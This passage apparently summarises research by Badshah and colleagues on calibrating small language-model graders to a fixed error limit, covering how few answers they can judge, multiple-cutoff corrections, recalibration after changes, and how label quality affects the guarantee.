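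Strict error limits leave most of the grading to people. At a 5% limit, each of the four graders gave verdicts on at most 21% of the answers in each of the four question sets. These graders were small models, and a stronger one might give verdicts on more answers.

The formal guarantee holds for cutoffs chosen in advance. Trying many cutoffs on the same labels makes it more likely that a bad cutoff will qualify by luck. Badshah and colleagues also tested a stricter version that accounts for trying many cutoffs. For Qwen3-8B at a 10% error limit, it reduced the share of answers judged on TriviaQA, an easier question set, from 63% to 1%. At a 20% limit, the share fell only from 100% to 93%. Without the stricter version, average error rates still stayed within the limit in every test, but individual calibrations could have exceeded it.

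The limit applies to all accepted verdicts together. A 10% limit allows 100 errors in 1,000 accepted verdicts, and all 100 could be false rejections. An owner who cares more about one kind of error needs a separate limit for it. A change in the task, the answering model or the grader also requires a new calibration. Changes in web search results did less harm in the researchers' tests. After about three months, searches returned many different pages, but average error rates stayed within the limits.

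The guarantee also depends on the labels, because it counts any disagreement with them as an error. The method is meant for human labels, but in most of the experiments a small language model supplied them by comparing each answer with a reference answer. When the labels instead required an exact match with the reference, the share of answers that one grader could judge on another question set within a 15% error limit fell from 56% to zero. Exact matching marks correct answers as wrong if they are worded differently, so a grader that accepts them appears to make more mistakes. Human labelers can cause the opposite problem if they share a habit with the grader, such as marking down informal answers. The guarantee will then hold even though many rejections are wrong by the intended standard.
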